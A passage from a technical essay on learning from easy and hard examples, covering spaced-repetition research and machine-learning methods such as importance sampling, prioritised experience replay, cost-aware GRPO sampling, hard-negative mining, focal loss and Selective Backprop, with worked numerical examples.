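Kornell and Bjork traced this to students dropping cards too early. In a third experiment, 75% of the cards that students dropped had been answered correctly fewer than twice. On the final test, students recalled 19% of the words dropped without a correct answer, 62% of those dropped after one, and 88% of those dropped after two. The students chose when to drop each word, so these figures may partly reflect which words and students were involved. In the fourth experiment, the computer dropped the words. Recall was significantly worse when words were dropped after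 one correct answer than when none were dropped, although only eight students remained in that comparison. Dropping words after two correct answers did no significant harm.

An earlier experiment by Pyc and Rawson, which Kornell and Bjork cite, found that students learned as much in less time when a computer dropped words and they could spend the time on others. Dropping known words can probably work if the rule waits for more than one success and brings the words back later, as Kornell and Bjork recommend. Most students left to themselves use a worse rule. Research by Karpicke that Purdue University describes also found that many students dropped words once they could recall them and then remembered them poorly.

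In *The Benefits of Covert Retrieval Practice*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught 30 Japanese words to 58 Chinese speakers. As in earlier studies, those who practised recall with feedback did better than those who only reread, after 15 minutes, 30 days and 50 days.

### How difficult practice should be

Waiting to review each card until it is almost forgotten may add the most stability per review, but in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance* (2020), Eglington and Pavlik argued that this strategy ignores how long reviews take. A wrong answer takes longer than a right one because the student then has to study the correction. If a right answer takes 4 seconds and a wrong one takes 12, a student can fit in about 12 reviews a minute of cards she has a 90% chance of recalling, but only about 7 of cards at 40%.

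In *Easier practice can be more efficient*, Eglington describes testing this by simulating thousands of students learning Japanese vocabulary. Each practised words that a model predicted they could recall with a given probability. The simulated students learned more per second when that probability was around 90% than when it was 40%. A test a few days after practice confirmed this in real students who had practised at several levels. The best level depends on the material, and Eglington reports that harder practice can be more efficient in anatomy and physiology, where students learn more from working out why an answer was wrong.

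*Optimizing Learning Efficiency* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined a related trade-off, between repetition and spacing, with about 1,600 participants. Everyone had 72 trials to learn 12 Indonesian words, with other material filling the gaps. One group saw each word twice, about 36 trials apart, and another saw it six times, about 12 trials apart. More repetitions improved recall, especially for hard words. In the first experiment, each extra repetition raised final recall by about 14 percentage points for hard words and 9 for easy ones. However, the test came within minutes, and the advantage of wide spacing often shows only after days.

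The time argument does not apply to ordinary network training, where an easy example takes as much computing as a hard one. Robert Wilson, Amitai Shenhav and colleagues made a different argument for moderate difficulty in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (2019), where they derived the error rate at which a simple learner improves fastest.

Consider someone who must judge whether a cloud of dots drifts left or right. The dots supply evidence of strength Δ for the correct answer, and the person perceives it with random noise. Let k be the person's precision, which is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, then

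error rate = Φ(−kΔ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Learning means raising k. A learner who does this by gradient descent on the error rate improves at a speed proportional to the slope of the error rate with respect to k:

speed of learning ∝ Δ × e^(−(kΔ)²/2)

The trainer chooses Δ. When Δ is close to zero, the dots are nearly random and extra precision hardly helps, so the first factor is tiny. When Δ is large, the person is almost always right, so the second factor is tiny. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives 1 − (kΔ)² = 0, so the speed is greatest at kΔ = 1. The error rate there is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, so about 84% of answers are correct.

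To keep kΔ at 1, the trainer has to make the dot task harder as the learner improves. Precision then grows in proportion to the square root of training time. If the difficulty never changes, precision eventually grows only with the square root of the logarithm of time, because nearly every trial has become easy.

The figure of 16% depends on the type of noise and on what the learner minimises. The same calculation gives 18% with Laplace noise, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, and 25% with Cauchy noise, whose tails are fatter still. For a classifier with one weight k, trained with cross-entropy on an input of size Δ, the gradient has size Δ × (1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kΔ)). This is largest when p is about 0.78, which is an error rate of about 22%.

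That calculation also explains why the rule is consistent with the earlier result that a network's error keeps growing as p falls. In Wilson and colleagues' task, hard examples have weak evidence, so the Jacobian (here just Δ) shrinks as the error grows, and the learner is never worse than chance on average. In a real dataset, an example can be hard because the network is confidently wrong about strong evidence, and its gradient is then large. Wilson and colleagues tested their rule on artificial networks and on a model of how animals learn to judge motion, but not on students. A student with a stack of vocabulary cards cannot adjust the evidence on each card, so the rule does not determine how many she should get wrong.

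### Where the comparison breaks down

The first difference is that people forget as time passes. In FSRS, the retrievability of a card falls every day even if the student learns nothing else. A network's parameters don't change between training steps, so neither does the probability it gives an example. It forgets only when training on other examples changes those parameters. Applying a review schedule to a network therefore means measuring intervals in training steps instead of days.

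Recall itself also strengthens human memory. In Soderstrom, Kerr and Bjork's experiments, tests improved what students remembered a week later, even though the students received no feedback on the answers they typed. When a neural network makes a prediction without a label, its weights don't change, because there is no loss from which to compute a gradient.

The gain from a successful recall also complicates the wider argument about easy examples, because a student who answers correctly has apparently made no error to learn from. Andy Matuschak's *Two-component model of memory* explains why continued practice can still help. A correct answer may barely change the chance of recall today but slow its later decline. The loss on a training example measures only the equivalent of today's chance of recall. It does not distinguish between two photographs that a network classifies with the same probability,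 even if the network's answer on one is easier to disturb.

People may also store surprising events differently. Rouhani and colleagues propose that a large enough prediction error can start a separate memory, while a small error updates an existing memory. Gradient descent has no such threshold, and every example changes the same parameters.

The last difference favours the network. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), Howard and Whitaker describe training a language model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. Its training loss fell abruptly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the start of the third, and barely changed in between. They suspected that the model had memorised the questions after seeing each one once.

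To test this, Howard and Whitaker raised and lowered the learning rate within each of two epochs and kept the questions in the same order. In the second epoch, the loss fell sharply on questions that the model had first seen at a high learning rate, then rose again on questions it had first seen at a low one. During the fall, the loss rose on questions outside the training set. They offer memorisation as a hypothesis that fits these curves, but did not measure it for each question. If they are right, a question can become an easy example after one exposure while the model learns little that helps with others. By comparison, Kornell and Bjork's students often needed several attempts to recall a Swahili word.

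Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, has suggested that human forgetfulness may be an advantage. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) proposes that brains resemble enormous networks trained at very high learning rates on small, varied datasets. Such a learner would do badly for a long time and fail to memorise much of what it saw, but would eventually generalise better than current language models. On this view, extensive memorisation hinders abstraction. Branwen calls the essay speculative, gives it a confidence rating of "unlikely", and proposes testing the idea on multi-trillion-parameter models.

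Gwern also points out that children do not seek out the most informative material, since they may watch the same video hundreds of times. Munro's 1991 rule started from a similar observation about repetition. The idea that memorisation hinders abstraction at least partly conflicts with the 2019 argument that a learner may have to memorise rare cases to predict new ones well.

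## Sampling examples in proportion to their gradients

Removing an easy example from training loses whatever the model would still have learned from it. Training software can avoid that loss by drawing the example less often and multiplying its gradient, each time it is drawn, to make up for the missed turns. On average, the parameters move exactly as they would in ordinary training. This technique is called importance sampling, and statisticians also use it to estimate the chance of rare events.

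### Why the average update stays the same

Let g_i be the gradient on example i in a dataset of N examples. Ideally, each step would follow the average of all N gradients. Stochastic gradient descent estimates that average from a few of them. In the simplest case, it draws one example, each with probability 1/N, and uses that example's gradient as the estimate.

Importance sampling draws example i with some other probability q_i and uses the estimate

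g_i / (N × q_i)

An example with half the usual probability therefore counts double. To find the average over many draws, multiply each possible estimate by its probability and add up the results:

sum of q_i × g_i / (N × q_i) = (1/N) × sum of g_i

The probabilities cancel, which leaves the ordinary average. This works with any probabilities, as long as every example with a nonzero gradient has some chance of being sampled.

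The choice of probabilities does affect the noise, and noise slows training. Katharopoulos and Fleuret show that the expected progress of one step towards the best parameters equals the progress from the full average gradient, minus the squared learning rate times the variance of the estimate. The variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true average gradient. It can also be written as the estimate's average squared length minus the squared length of the true average. The true average is fixed, so only the estimate's average squared length matters:

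average squared length = (1/N²) × sum of (length of g_i)² / q_i

The average length of the estimate is the same for any probabilities, because q_i cancels again. The average of the squared lengths is never smaller than the square of the average length, and the two are equal only when all the lengths are the same. The noise is therefore lowest when every possible estimate has the same length, which happens when each example's probability is proportional to the length of its gradient.

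Zhao and Zhang (2014), in *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling*, derived this rule for convex losses, whose local minima are all global. They noted that Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm*, had suggested the same or similar probabilities. Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015), in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, gave a general proof and applied the rule to neural networks.

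### An example with 100 examples

Suppose a dataset has 90 easy examples with gradients of length 0.01 and 10 hard ones with gradients of length 1. The lengths add up to 10.9, so proportional sampling picks each example with probability equal to its gradient's length divided by 10.9.

| | Each easy example | Each hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.01 | 1 |
| Probability under uniform sampling | 0.01 | 0.01 |
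| Probability under proportional sampling | 0.0009 | 0.092 |
| Multiplier, 1 / (N × q) | 10.9 | 0.109 |
| Length after reweighting | 0.109 | 0.109 |

With uniform sampling, the average squared length of the estimate is (90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 1) / 100, or about 0.100. With proportional sampling it is 0.109², or about 0.012, which is 8.4 times lower. If the gradients largely cancel one another, the variance falls by nearly the same factor. If they all point the same way, every draw under proportional sampling gives the true average, so the variance is zero.

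The easy examples now make up 8% of the draws instead of 90%, but they contribute as much to the average update as before. Their contribution is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 under uniform sampling and 0.083 × 0.109 = 0.009 under proportional sampling. Importance sampling thus relies on the claim that low error means a small update, but not on the claim that a small update contributes little.

For the same reason, reweighted sampling cannot correct an imbalance in the data. In the object detectors that Lin and colleagues studied, many tiny gradients from background boxes outweighed a few large ones from objects, and reweighting would preserve that balance. Reweighted sampling also leaves the average influence of a mislabelled example unchanged, even though it draws the example more often. Selecting hard examples without reweighting changes both the balance and the influence of mislabelled examples.

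In Zhao and Zhang's analysis, the possible gain from importance sampling is the average squared gradient length divided by the square of the average length. This ratio is 1, meaning no gain, if all gradients are equally long, and 8.4 in the example. For general convex losses, their bound on the remaining error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T with both uniform and importance sampling. Importance sampling only lowers the constant factor, but in the example that cuts the number of steps needed for a given guarantee by a factor of 8.4.

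### Outdated scores

The ideal probabilities depend on the gradients at the current parameters, which change at every step, so in practice the software has to use older scores or approximations. The average update is still correct, because the multiplier depends on the probability actually used, even if the score behind it was poor. But poor scores can make the updates much noisier.

Suppose one of the 90 easy examples undergoes a forgetting event and its gradient grows from 0.01 to 1, but its score stays at 0.01. When the software finally samples it, it still multiplies the gradient by 10.9, so the update is 100 times as large as usual. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an example with a score of zero is never sampled and has an infinite weight.

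The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a constant to every score. Adding 0.1 in the example reduces the forgotten example's multiplier from 10.9 to 1.9. It also raises the average squared length before the forgetting event from 0.012 to 0.019, still far below 0.100. Alain and colleagues found that the larger constant they needed for a higher learning rate removed part of the benefit.

*Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues, 2025) addresses a circular problem, in which the best sampling probabilities depend on the solution, but finding the solution efficiently requires good probabilities. Its method updates the parameters and the probabilities together, and provably does as well in the long run as a method that uses the best probabilities from the start. The proof covers convex problems with linear constraints, so it does not apply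 to deep networks.

### Cheap substitutes for the gradient length

During ordinary training, software adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch without computing the length of each one. For a fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output, Alain and colleagues could recover each length from a normal backward pass by multiplying the length of the layer's input by the length of the gradient on its output. This shortcut fails for convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Even where it works, computing an example's gradient length takes nearly all the work of training on that example.

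Alain and colleagues therefore used several machines. One trained the network while three others kept recomputing the gradient lengths and sent the first machine one number per example. In tests on about 600,000 small photographs of house numbers, with 50 runs per setting, the training loss fell faster than with uniform sampling and reached zero, but the final test error was the same, at about 7.5%.

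Examples can also be sampled by their loss. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017), in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, found that on handwritten digits, sampling by exact gradient length took more than 100 times as long as sampling by loss. To avoid the forward pass needed to compute the loss, they trained a small second network to predict it from each image's category and up to ten of its previous losses. The method trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 about 30% faster than uniform sampling.

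But their 2018 paper showed that the loss ranks hard examples poorly, so they used the error at the logits instead. The length of the parameter gradient is at most the size of this error times a factor that depends on the network's weights and internal values. They replaced that factor with its largest value over all examples. This constant cancels when the scores are normalised into probabilities, so one forward pass is enough to compute them.

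The software runs a forward pass on a large random group of examples, computes a score for each, and then draws a smaller batch from the group for training. In the experiments on small images, the group had 640 images and the batch 128. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, training on an ordinary batch of 128 takes 3 × 128 = 384 units of time. Training on the sampled batch takes 640 + 384 = 1,024 units, or 2.7 times as long. Training on all 640 images would take 1,920 units, so even if the sampled batch were as accurate, it would be only 1.9 times as fast.

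Early in training, most gradients have similar lengths, so importance sampling reduces noise only a little. The method therefore starts with uniform sampling and keeps estimating how many times larger a uniform batch would have to be to reduce the noise as much as importance sampling would. It switches to importance sampling once this ratio passes a threshold. In the 100-example dataset, the ratio would be 8.4, above the 2.7 that guarantees a speedup. Katharopoulos and Fleuret found that a threshold of 1.5 was enough in practice.

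They gave every method the same amount of computing time. On CIFAR-10, their method had a test error of 7.9%, against 8.7% for uniform sampling. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the errors were 32% and 34%. The largest gain came from fine-tuning a classifier, already trained on a large general collection of photographs, to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. After half an hour the error was 28.1%, against 33.7% for uniform sampling, which fits the idea that a pretrained network handles many examples correctly almost immediately. When a network read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, sampling by loss slowed training, while their method reduced the error from 11.4% to 10.6%.

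### Prioritised experience replay

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding its actions. Many agents store recent experience in a replay memory and train on random samples from it. Each stored item, called a transition, records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the next situation. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) proposed replaying surprising transitions more often.

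Schaul and colleagues measured surprise by the temporal-difference (TD) error. The agent predicts the value of each situation, meaning the total future reward from it. The TD error is the reward the agent received plus the value it predicts for the next situation, minus the value it had predicted for the current one. Rewards further in the future count for slightly less. The TD error is a prediction error like the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. They also cite evidence that rodents' brains replay experiences with large TD errors more often. In their algorithm, the update equals the TD error times the sensitivity of the prediction to the parameters, so the size of the TD error has the same role as the error at the logits in a classifier.

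The probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = p_i^α / (sum of p_k^α)

where p_i is the size of the TD error plus a small constant. If α is 0, all transitions are equally likely, and if α is 1, the probabilities are proportional to the priorities. Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 for this version. A transition with an error of 1 then comes up about 16 times as often as one with an error of 0.01, instead of 100 times.

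The correction is only partial at first. The software multiplies each update by

(1 / (N × P(i)))^β

and raises β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. Full importance sampling corresponds to β = 1, so until the end the method partly favours surprising transitions. Schaul and colleagues argue that this bias matters little early on, since the agent's behaviour, and therefore its data, keeps changing anyway. They also divide all the multipliers by the largest one, so that the correction can only shrink an update. A surprising transition then produces many small steps instead of a few large ones, which suits networks whose gradients are reliable only close to the current parameters.

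The software updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. If it always replayed the transition with the largest error, one with a small error on its first visit might be replaced by newer experience before it was replayed again. Drawing at random with the probabilities above reduces this risk. New transitions enter the memory with the highest priority, so the agent should replay each one at least once.

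Schaul and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games with DQN, an agent from Google DeepMind. A version that based priorities on each transition's rank, rather than setting them proportionally, scored higher than uniform replay in 41 of 49 games. It raised the median score from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. With Double DQN, a stronger agent, the proportional version raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%, and learning was about twice as fast overall. These results were state of the art at the time. The TD error can mislead when rewards are random, because an unpredictable reward keeps producing large errors however well the agent has learned.

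The method transferred less well to image classification. In their 2018 comparison, Katharopoulos and Fleuret found that the method gave some speedup on CIFAR-10 but none on the harder CIFAR-100, where only their own method was faster than uniform sampling. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same formulas to train language models and models that also process images.

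### Charging each example for its computation

All these methods assume that every example takes the same amount of compute to process. This is false in reinforcement learning for language models, where training on a long chain of reasoning can take ten times as much compute as training on a short answer. Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, worked out which sampling probabilities reach a given accuracy with the least total compute.

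The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the average squared length of the estimate. The total cost is therefore proportional to that quantity times the average cost per draw. Mohri and colleagues prove that the product is smallest when

q_i is proportional to (length of g_i) / √c_i

where c_i is the cost of example i. Suppose two examples both have gradients of length 1, but one costs 1 unit and the other 9. With equal probabilities, the average squared length is 1 and the average cost is 5, so the product is 5. The formula makes the cheap example come up three times in four. The average squared length rises to 1.33, but the average cost falls to 3, so the product is 4. Training takes a third more steps but 20% less computation.

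They applied this to GRPO, a method in which a language model writes several responses to each problem and training makes the better ones more likely. Each response has an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. GRPO already computes advantages, so using their sizes to estimate gradient lengths takes almost no extra computation. The sizes correlated almost perfectly with the true gradient lengths. They used the number of tokens in the problem and response to estimate how much computation each response required.

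With a model of 8 billion parameters, cost-aware sampling matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using 51% fewer tokens. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy using 28% fewer tokens, then reached 65.6%, compared with 61.3% for ordinary GRPO. The larger models' best accuracy hardly changed. These savings cover only the stage in which training updates the model, since the model still has to generate all the responses first.

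Some of the saving probably comes from responses with zero advantage, which occur when all the answers to a problem are right or all are wrong. Cost-aware sampling never draws them, which loses nothing because their gradient is zero. Compared with a version of GRPO that already replaced such problems, cost-aware sampling produced a saving of 13% for the small model, and only with smoothing. Without smoothing, its best accuracy was slightly below that version's. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proposes a related method that samples whole problems in proportion to the spread of their rewards and reweights the updates.

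### Why large training runs rarely use it

Standard language-model training still draws text uniformly, according to *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026). One obstacle is that storing each example's last loss takes memory in proportion to the dataset, which is impractical with billions of examples. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* instead trains a predictor of difficulty alongside the language model, much like the small network that Katharopoulos and Fleuret used in 2017. Direct comparisons of importance samplers have often used small datasets. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025), for example, tested several samplers on two collections of small images.

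The possible gain is probably smaller too. A passage of 1,000 tokens mixes predictable and unpredictable ones, so the gradients of whole passages are likely to differ less in length than those of single photographs. Large batches already reduce the noise, since its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size.

The optimal rule also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam or something similar. Under Adam, an example with a small gradient can still cause a large step if it mostly affects parameters whose gradients are usually tiny. Schaul and colleagues suggested scoring examples by how much they change the weights instead. Sampling by gradient size can still help under Adam, which Katharopoulos and Fleuret used when they got their gain on pixel-by-pixel digits.

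Reducing gradient noise also doesn't help if that noise is not what limits the result. In *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026) used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to train other systems. They applied importance sampling to the level of noise added to an image instead of to the choice of image. When they used a diffusion model to build 3D objects from text descriptions, this reduced the variance of the gradient as much as using 20% more computing would have. Reusing each rendering of the object, which takes a lot of computing to produce, for several noise levels helped more, and the combined techniques made the computation two to three times as effective. When they used the same techniques to train a fast image generator to imitate a diffusion model, the variance fell about tenfold, but a standard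 measure of image quality did not improve.

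## Training on hard examples and on mistakes

Many methods simpler than importance sampling favour hard examples without reweighting them. This biased selection changes the objective, so lower noise cannot justify it. These methods must either produce a better model or save enough time to make up for a slightly worse one.

### The perceptron

The oldest method of this kind is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. It is a linear classifier with two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and its answer is the sign of w · x, the score that the weights w give the input x. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the rule is

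new w = w + y × x

Suppose the weights are (1, −1) and the input (1, 2) belongs to the category +1. The score is 1 − 2 = −1, which has the wrong sign, so the weights change to (2, 1) and the score becomes 4.

On linearly separable data, the perceptron makes a limited number of updates, and the limit does not depend on the size of the dataset. Assume some weight vector u of length 1 gives every example a score of at least γ in favour of its correct category, and no input is longer than R. Each mistake triggers an update to the weights w that raises w · u by at least γ. The update raises the squared length of w by at most R², because w · x has the wrong sign and so the cross term cannot add to the length. If w starts at zero, then after k mistakes w · u is at least kγ and the length of w is at most R√k. Since w · u cannot exceed the length of w, k is at most (R/γ)². With R = 10 and γ = 1, the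 perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes.

However, the perceptron stops at the first boundary that separates the categories, even if that boundary almost touches some examples. Under cross-entropy, the small gradients from correctly classified examples would keep pushing the boundary away from them.

### Hard-negative mining in object detection

A detector that slides a window across an image may see 100,000 background patches for every object, according to Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*. They trace the standard remedy for this imbalance to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s:

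1. Train the detector on all the faces and a small random set of background patches.
2. Run it on more images and collect the background patches that it reports as faces.
3. Add these false alarms to the training set and train again.

This is hard-negative mining, where a "negative" is an example without the object. Felzenszwalb and colleagues later proved that a version for support vector machines reaches the same solution as training on the whole dataset. This works because examples beyond the hinge loss's margin have no gradient, so the software can safely drop them as long as it later checks whether they have become hard again.

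Deep networks made this cycle impractical, since training had to stop while the software searched many images for false alarms. Online hard example mining (OHEM), the method that Shrivastava and colleagues proposed, searches only within the one or two images of the current batch. They added it to Fast R-CNN, a detector that examines about 2,000 candidate regions per image and shares most of the computation between them. Fast R-CNN normally trained on 64 regions per image, a quarter of them objects and the rest background patches that slightly overlapped an object. OHEM replaces these rules with four steps:

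1. Run the shared layers once on the image.
2. Run the remaining layers forward on every region and compute its loss.
3. Sort the regions by loss. Where two overlap heavily, keep only the one with the higher loss, so that one mistake does not count several times.
4. Run the backward pass on the 64 regions with the highest loss.

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. OHEM raised this score from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, and from 19.7 to 22.6 on COCO, which is larger and harder. Its extra forward passes increased the time per training step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds.

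Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether hard regions need to be selected explicitly. Easy regions have small gradients, so training on nearly all regions might concentrate on the hard ones automatically. With batches of 2,048 regions instead of 128, and a higher learning rate to match, the score on VOC 2007 was 68.7. Ordinary training scored 67.2 and OHEM 69.9, so small gradients gave only part of the benefit of selecting hard regions.

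OHEM also ended with the lowest average loss over all regions, including the ones it had skipped. If the detector starts getting skipped regions wrong, their loss rises until OHEM selects them again.

### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues put the preference for hard examples into the loss itself. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, their focal loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

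With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. The values below use γ = 2, which they found worked best. The gradients are for a detector with one logit per decision.

| Probability of the correct answer | Cross-entropy loss | Focal loss | Cross-entropy gradient | Focal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00105 | 0.1 | 0.0029 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.173 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
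| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.865 | 0.9 | 1.10 |

At p = 0.9 the focal loss is 100 times lower than cross-entropy, but its gradient is only about 35 times smaller. The factor (1 − p)² also falls as p rises, which strengthens the gradient towards higher p and makes it slightly larger than under cross-entropy at p = 0.1.

In the earlier example of 1,000 easy background boxes and ten missed objects, the background boxes contributed a total gradient of 10 and the objects 9. Under the focal loss, these totals become 0.003 and 11, so the detector becomes more likely to report the objects.

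Lin and colleagues tested the loss on RetinaNet, a detector they designed. With plain cross-entropy, training diverged until they set the last layer's starting values so that every box began with a 1% probability of containing an object. With that change alone, the network scored 30.2 on COCO. Adding a fixed weight for objects raised the score to 31.1, and the focal loss raised it to 34.0. In a deeper version of the network, the focal loss scored 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best variant of OHEM. A larger RetinaNet reached 40.8, more than any previous detector.

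OHEM discards easy boxes, while the focal loss keeps all 100,000 or so boxes and gives the easy ones tiny weights. Lin and colleagues also tried a hinge loss that was zero above a certain value of p, but training was unstable. These comparisons suggest that easy boxes should have much less influence on a detector's training, but still some.

The focal loss also has a different optimum from cross-entropy. Suppose 90% of the boxes with a certain appearance contain an object. Cross-entropy is lowest when the detector gives them a probability of 0.9, but the focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.69. This does little harm to a detector's score, which depends on ranking boxes correctly, but it matters to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves.

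### When the hardest examples are too hard

Some networks learn distances instead of categories. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network that converts a photograph of a face into 128 numbers, the coordinates of a point on a sphere. Photographs of the same person should land close together. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor photograph, a positive (the same person) and a negative (someone else). If d_p and d_n are the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and the negative, the loss is

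loss = d_p − d_n + 0.2, or zero if that is negative

Suppose d_p is 0.5 and the margin is 0.2. A negative at 1.2 gives zero loss, so the triplet contributes no gradient. A negative at 0.3 is closer than the positive and gives a loss of 0.4. A negative at 0.6 is farther than the positive, but by less than the margin, and gives a loss of 0.1. Schroff and colleagues call negatives of this last kind semi-hard.

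Most triplets soon have zero loss, so the software has to search for useful ones. Schroff and colleagues searched within batches of about 1,800 faces instead of the whole dataset, partly because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would have dominated the hardest cases. Even within a batch, choosing the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, putting every face at the same point. Choosing semi-hard negatives helped to prevent this.

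The formula shows why gradient descent can lead to collapse. If the network maps all faces to the same point, both distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2. A triplet whose negative is closer than its positive has a loss above 0.2, so a network that trains only on these triplets can reduce its loss by collapsing. Semi-hard triplets have losses below 0.2, so collapse would increase their loss.

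Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, identified two further problems. When the anchor and the negative nearly coincide, the gradient mostly pushes them off the sphere, and rescaling them back onto it cancels most of the movement. The network also computes both points with the same parameters, so an update that moves the anchor towards the positive tends to move the negative with it. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (2017) adds that the direction between two nearly identical points is mostly noise, and proposes drawing negatives from a wide range of distances.

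Xuan and colleagues solved this by changing the loss so that, whenever the negative is closer than the positive, it ignores the positive and only pushes the negative away. Training on the hardest negatives then worked, and gave better image retrieval than earlier methods on datasets such as birds and cars, where pictures within one category vary a lot. So the hardest examples were informative, but the original loss gave gradients that did not correct the errors.

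Batch size matters too, because the hardest of 1,800 faces is usually more extreme than the hardest of a few dozen. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2017) used batches with several pictures of each of several people, and took the hardest positive and negative for each picture. With 72 pictures per batch, this method did much better than other ways of choosing triplets and did not collapse. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) reconciles this result with FaceNet by arguing that collapse is likely when the batch size far exceeds the number of coordinates.

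### Choosing batches by loss

In *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, Loshchilov and Hutter applied biased selection to ordinary classification. Their method ranks all training images by their latest known loss, highest first, and draws them with a probability that falls exponentially with rank. The parameter s is the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. If s is 100, the image with the highest loss is 100 times as likely to be drawn as the one with the lowest, and about 10 times as likely as the one in the middle. Because the probability depends only on rank, a single image with an enormous loss cannot dominate the batch.

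On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this made training about five times as fast. With tuned settings for both methods, the speedup was about three. With s at 100 million, the loss fell even faster for ten epochs but then stopped falling, and training sometimes diverged. Recomputing the losses of all images every two epochs largely solved this, which suggests that outdated rankings caused much of the problem. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, the method beat drawing images at random, but not the usual practice of shuffling the dataset and using every image once per epoch.

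Selective Backprop, which Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, proposed, does not need to store a loss for every image:

1. Run a forward pass on the next image and compute its loss.
2. Find the loss's percentile among recent losses, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the image with a probability equal to that fraction raised to the power β.
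4. When enough images have accumulated to fill a batch, run the backward pass on them.

With β = 1, the method keeps an image at the 90th percentile with 90% probability and one at the 10th percentile with 10% probability. With β = 2, the probabilities are 81% and 1%. Overall, the method keeps 1 / (β + 1) of the images.

Jiang and colleagues measured how long training took to get within 20% of ordinary training's final error. Selective Backprop was 3.4 times as fast as ordinary training on the large set of house numbers, which has many similar easy images, but only 1.2 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It helped most with hard images. After ten epochs, accuracy on one group of difficult test images was 29%, compared with 3% for ordinary training.

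Stronger selection sped up training further but raised the final error. The increase was about 0.9 percentage points when Selective Backprop kept 20% of CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points when it kept 25% of CIFAR-100. With enough time, ordinary training reached a lower error. When Jiang and colleagues randomly changed a fifth of CIFAR-10's labels, Selective Backprop learned the wrong labels and ended with a higher error.

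The saving is also smaller than you would expect from the number of skipped backward passes, because standard software cannot easily reuse the first forward pass and every selected image needs a second one. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) gives the total computation as M/3 + m, where M is the number of images examined, m is the number kept, and full training on one image counts as 1. Keeping half the images saves only a sixth of the computation, and keeping two thirds saves nothing.

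### Comparisons at equal compute

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested whether such methods help when every method gets the same amount of computing, and found a common flaw in earlier comparisons. A model usually reaches its best performance only after the learning rate has fallen close to zero. A selective method may, for example, finish in half the time ordinary training takes for the same number of steps. If researchers compare the two at that moment, ordinary training is only halfway through its schedule and looks worse than it would have with a shorter schedule. Kaddour and colleagues list Jiang and colleagues' work among those with this flaw, although Jiang and colleagues had also tried a schedule a fifth shorter and seen the same trends.

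Epoch counts can be similarly misleading. *Progressive Data Dropout* (M S, Hao and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports cutting "effective epochs" to as little as 12.4% of the usual number, but that figure alone does not show how much computing time the method saves.

Kaddour and colleagues pretrained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Each run had a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a reference machine, and the learning rate finished falling when the time ran out. They compared ordinary training with Selective Backprop and with RHO loss, which tries to favour examples whose loss further training could remove. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In the last column, time spent on selection did not count against the budget, so all three methods made the same number of updates.

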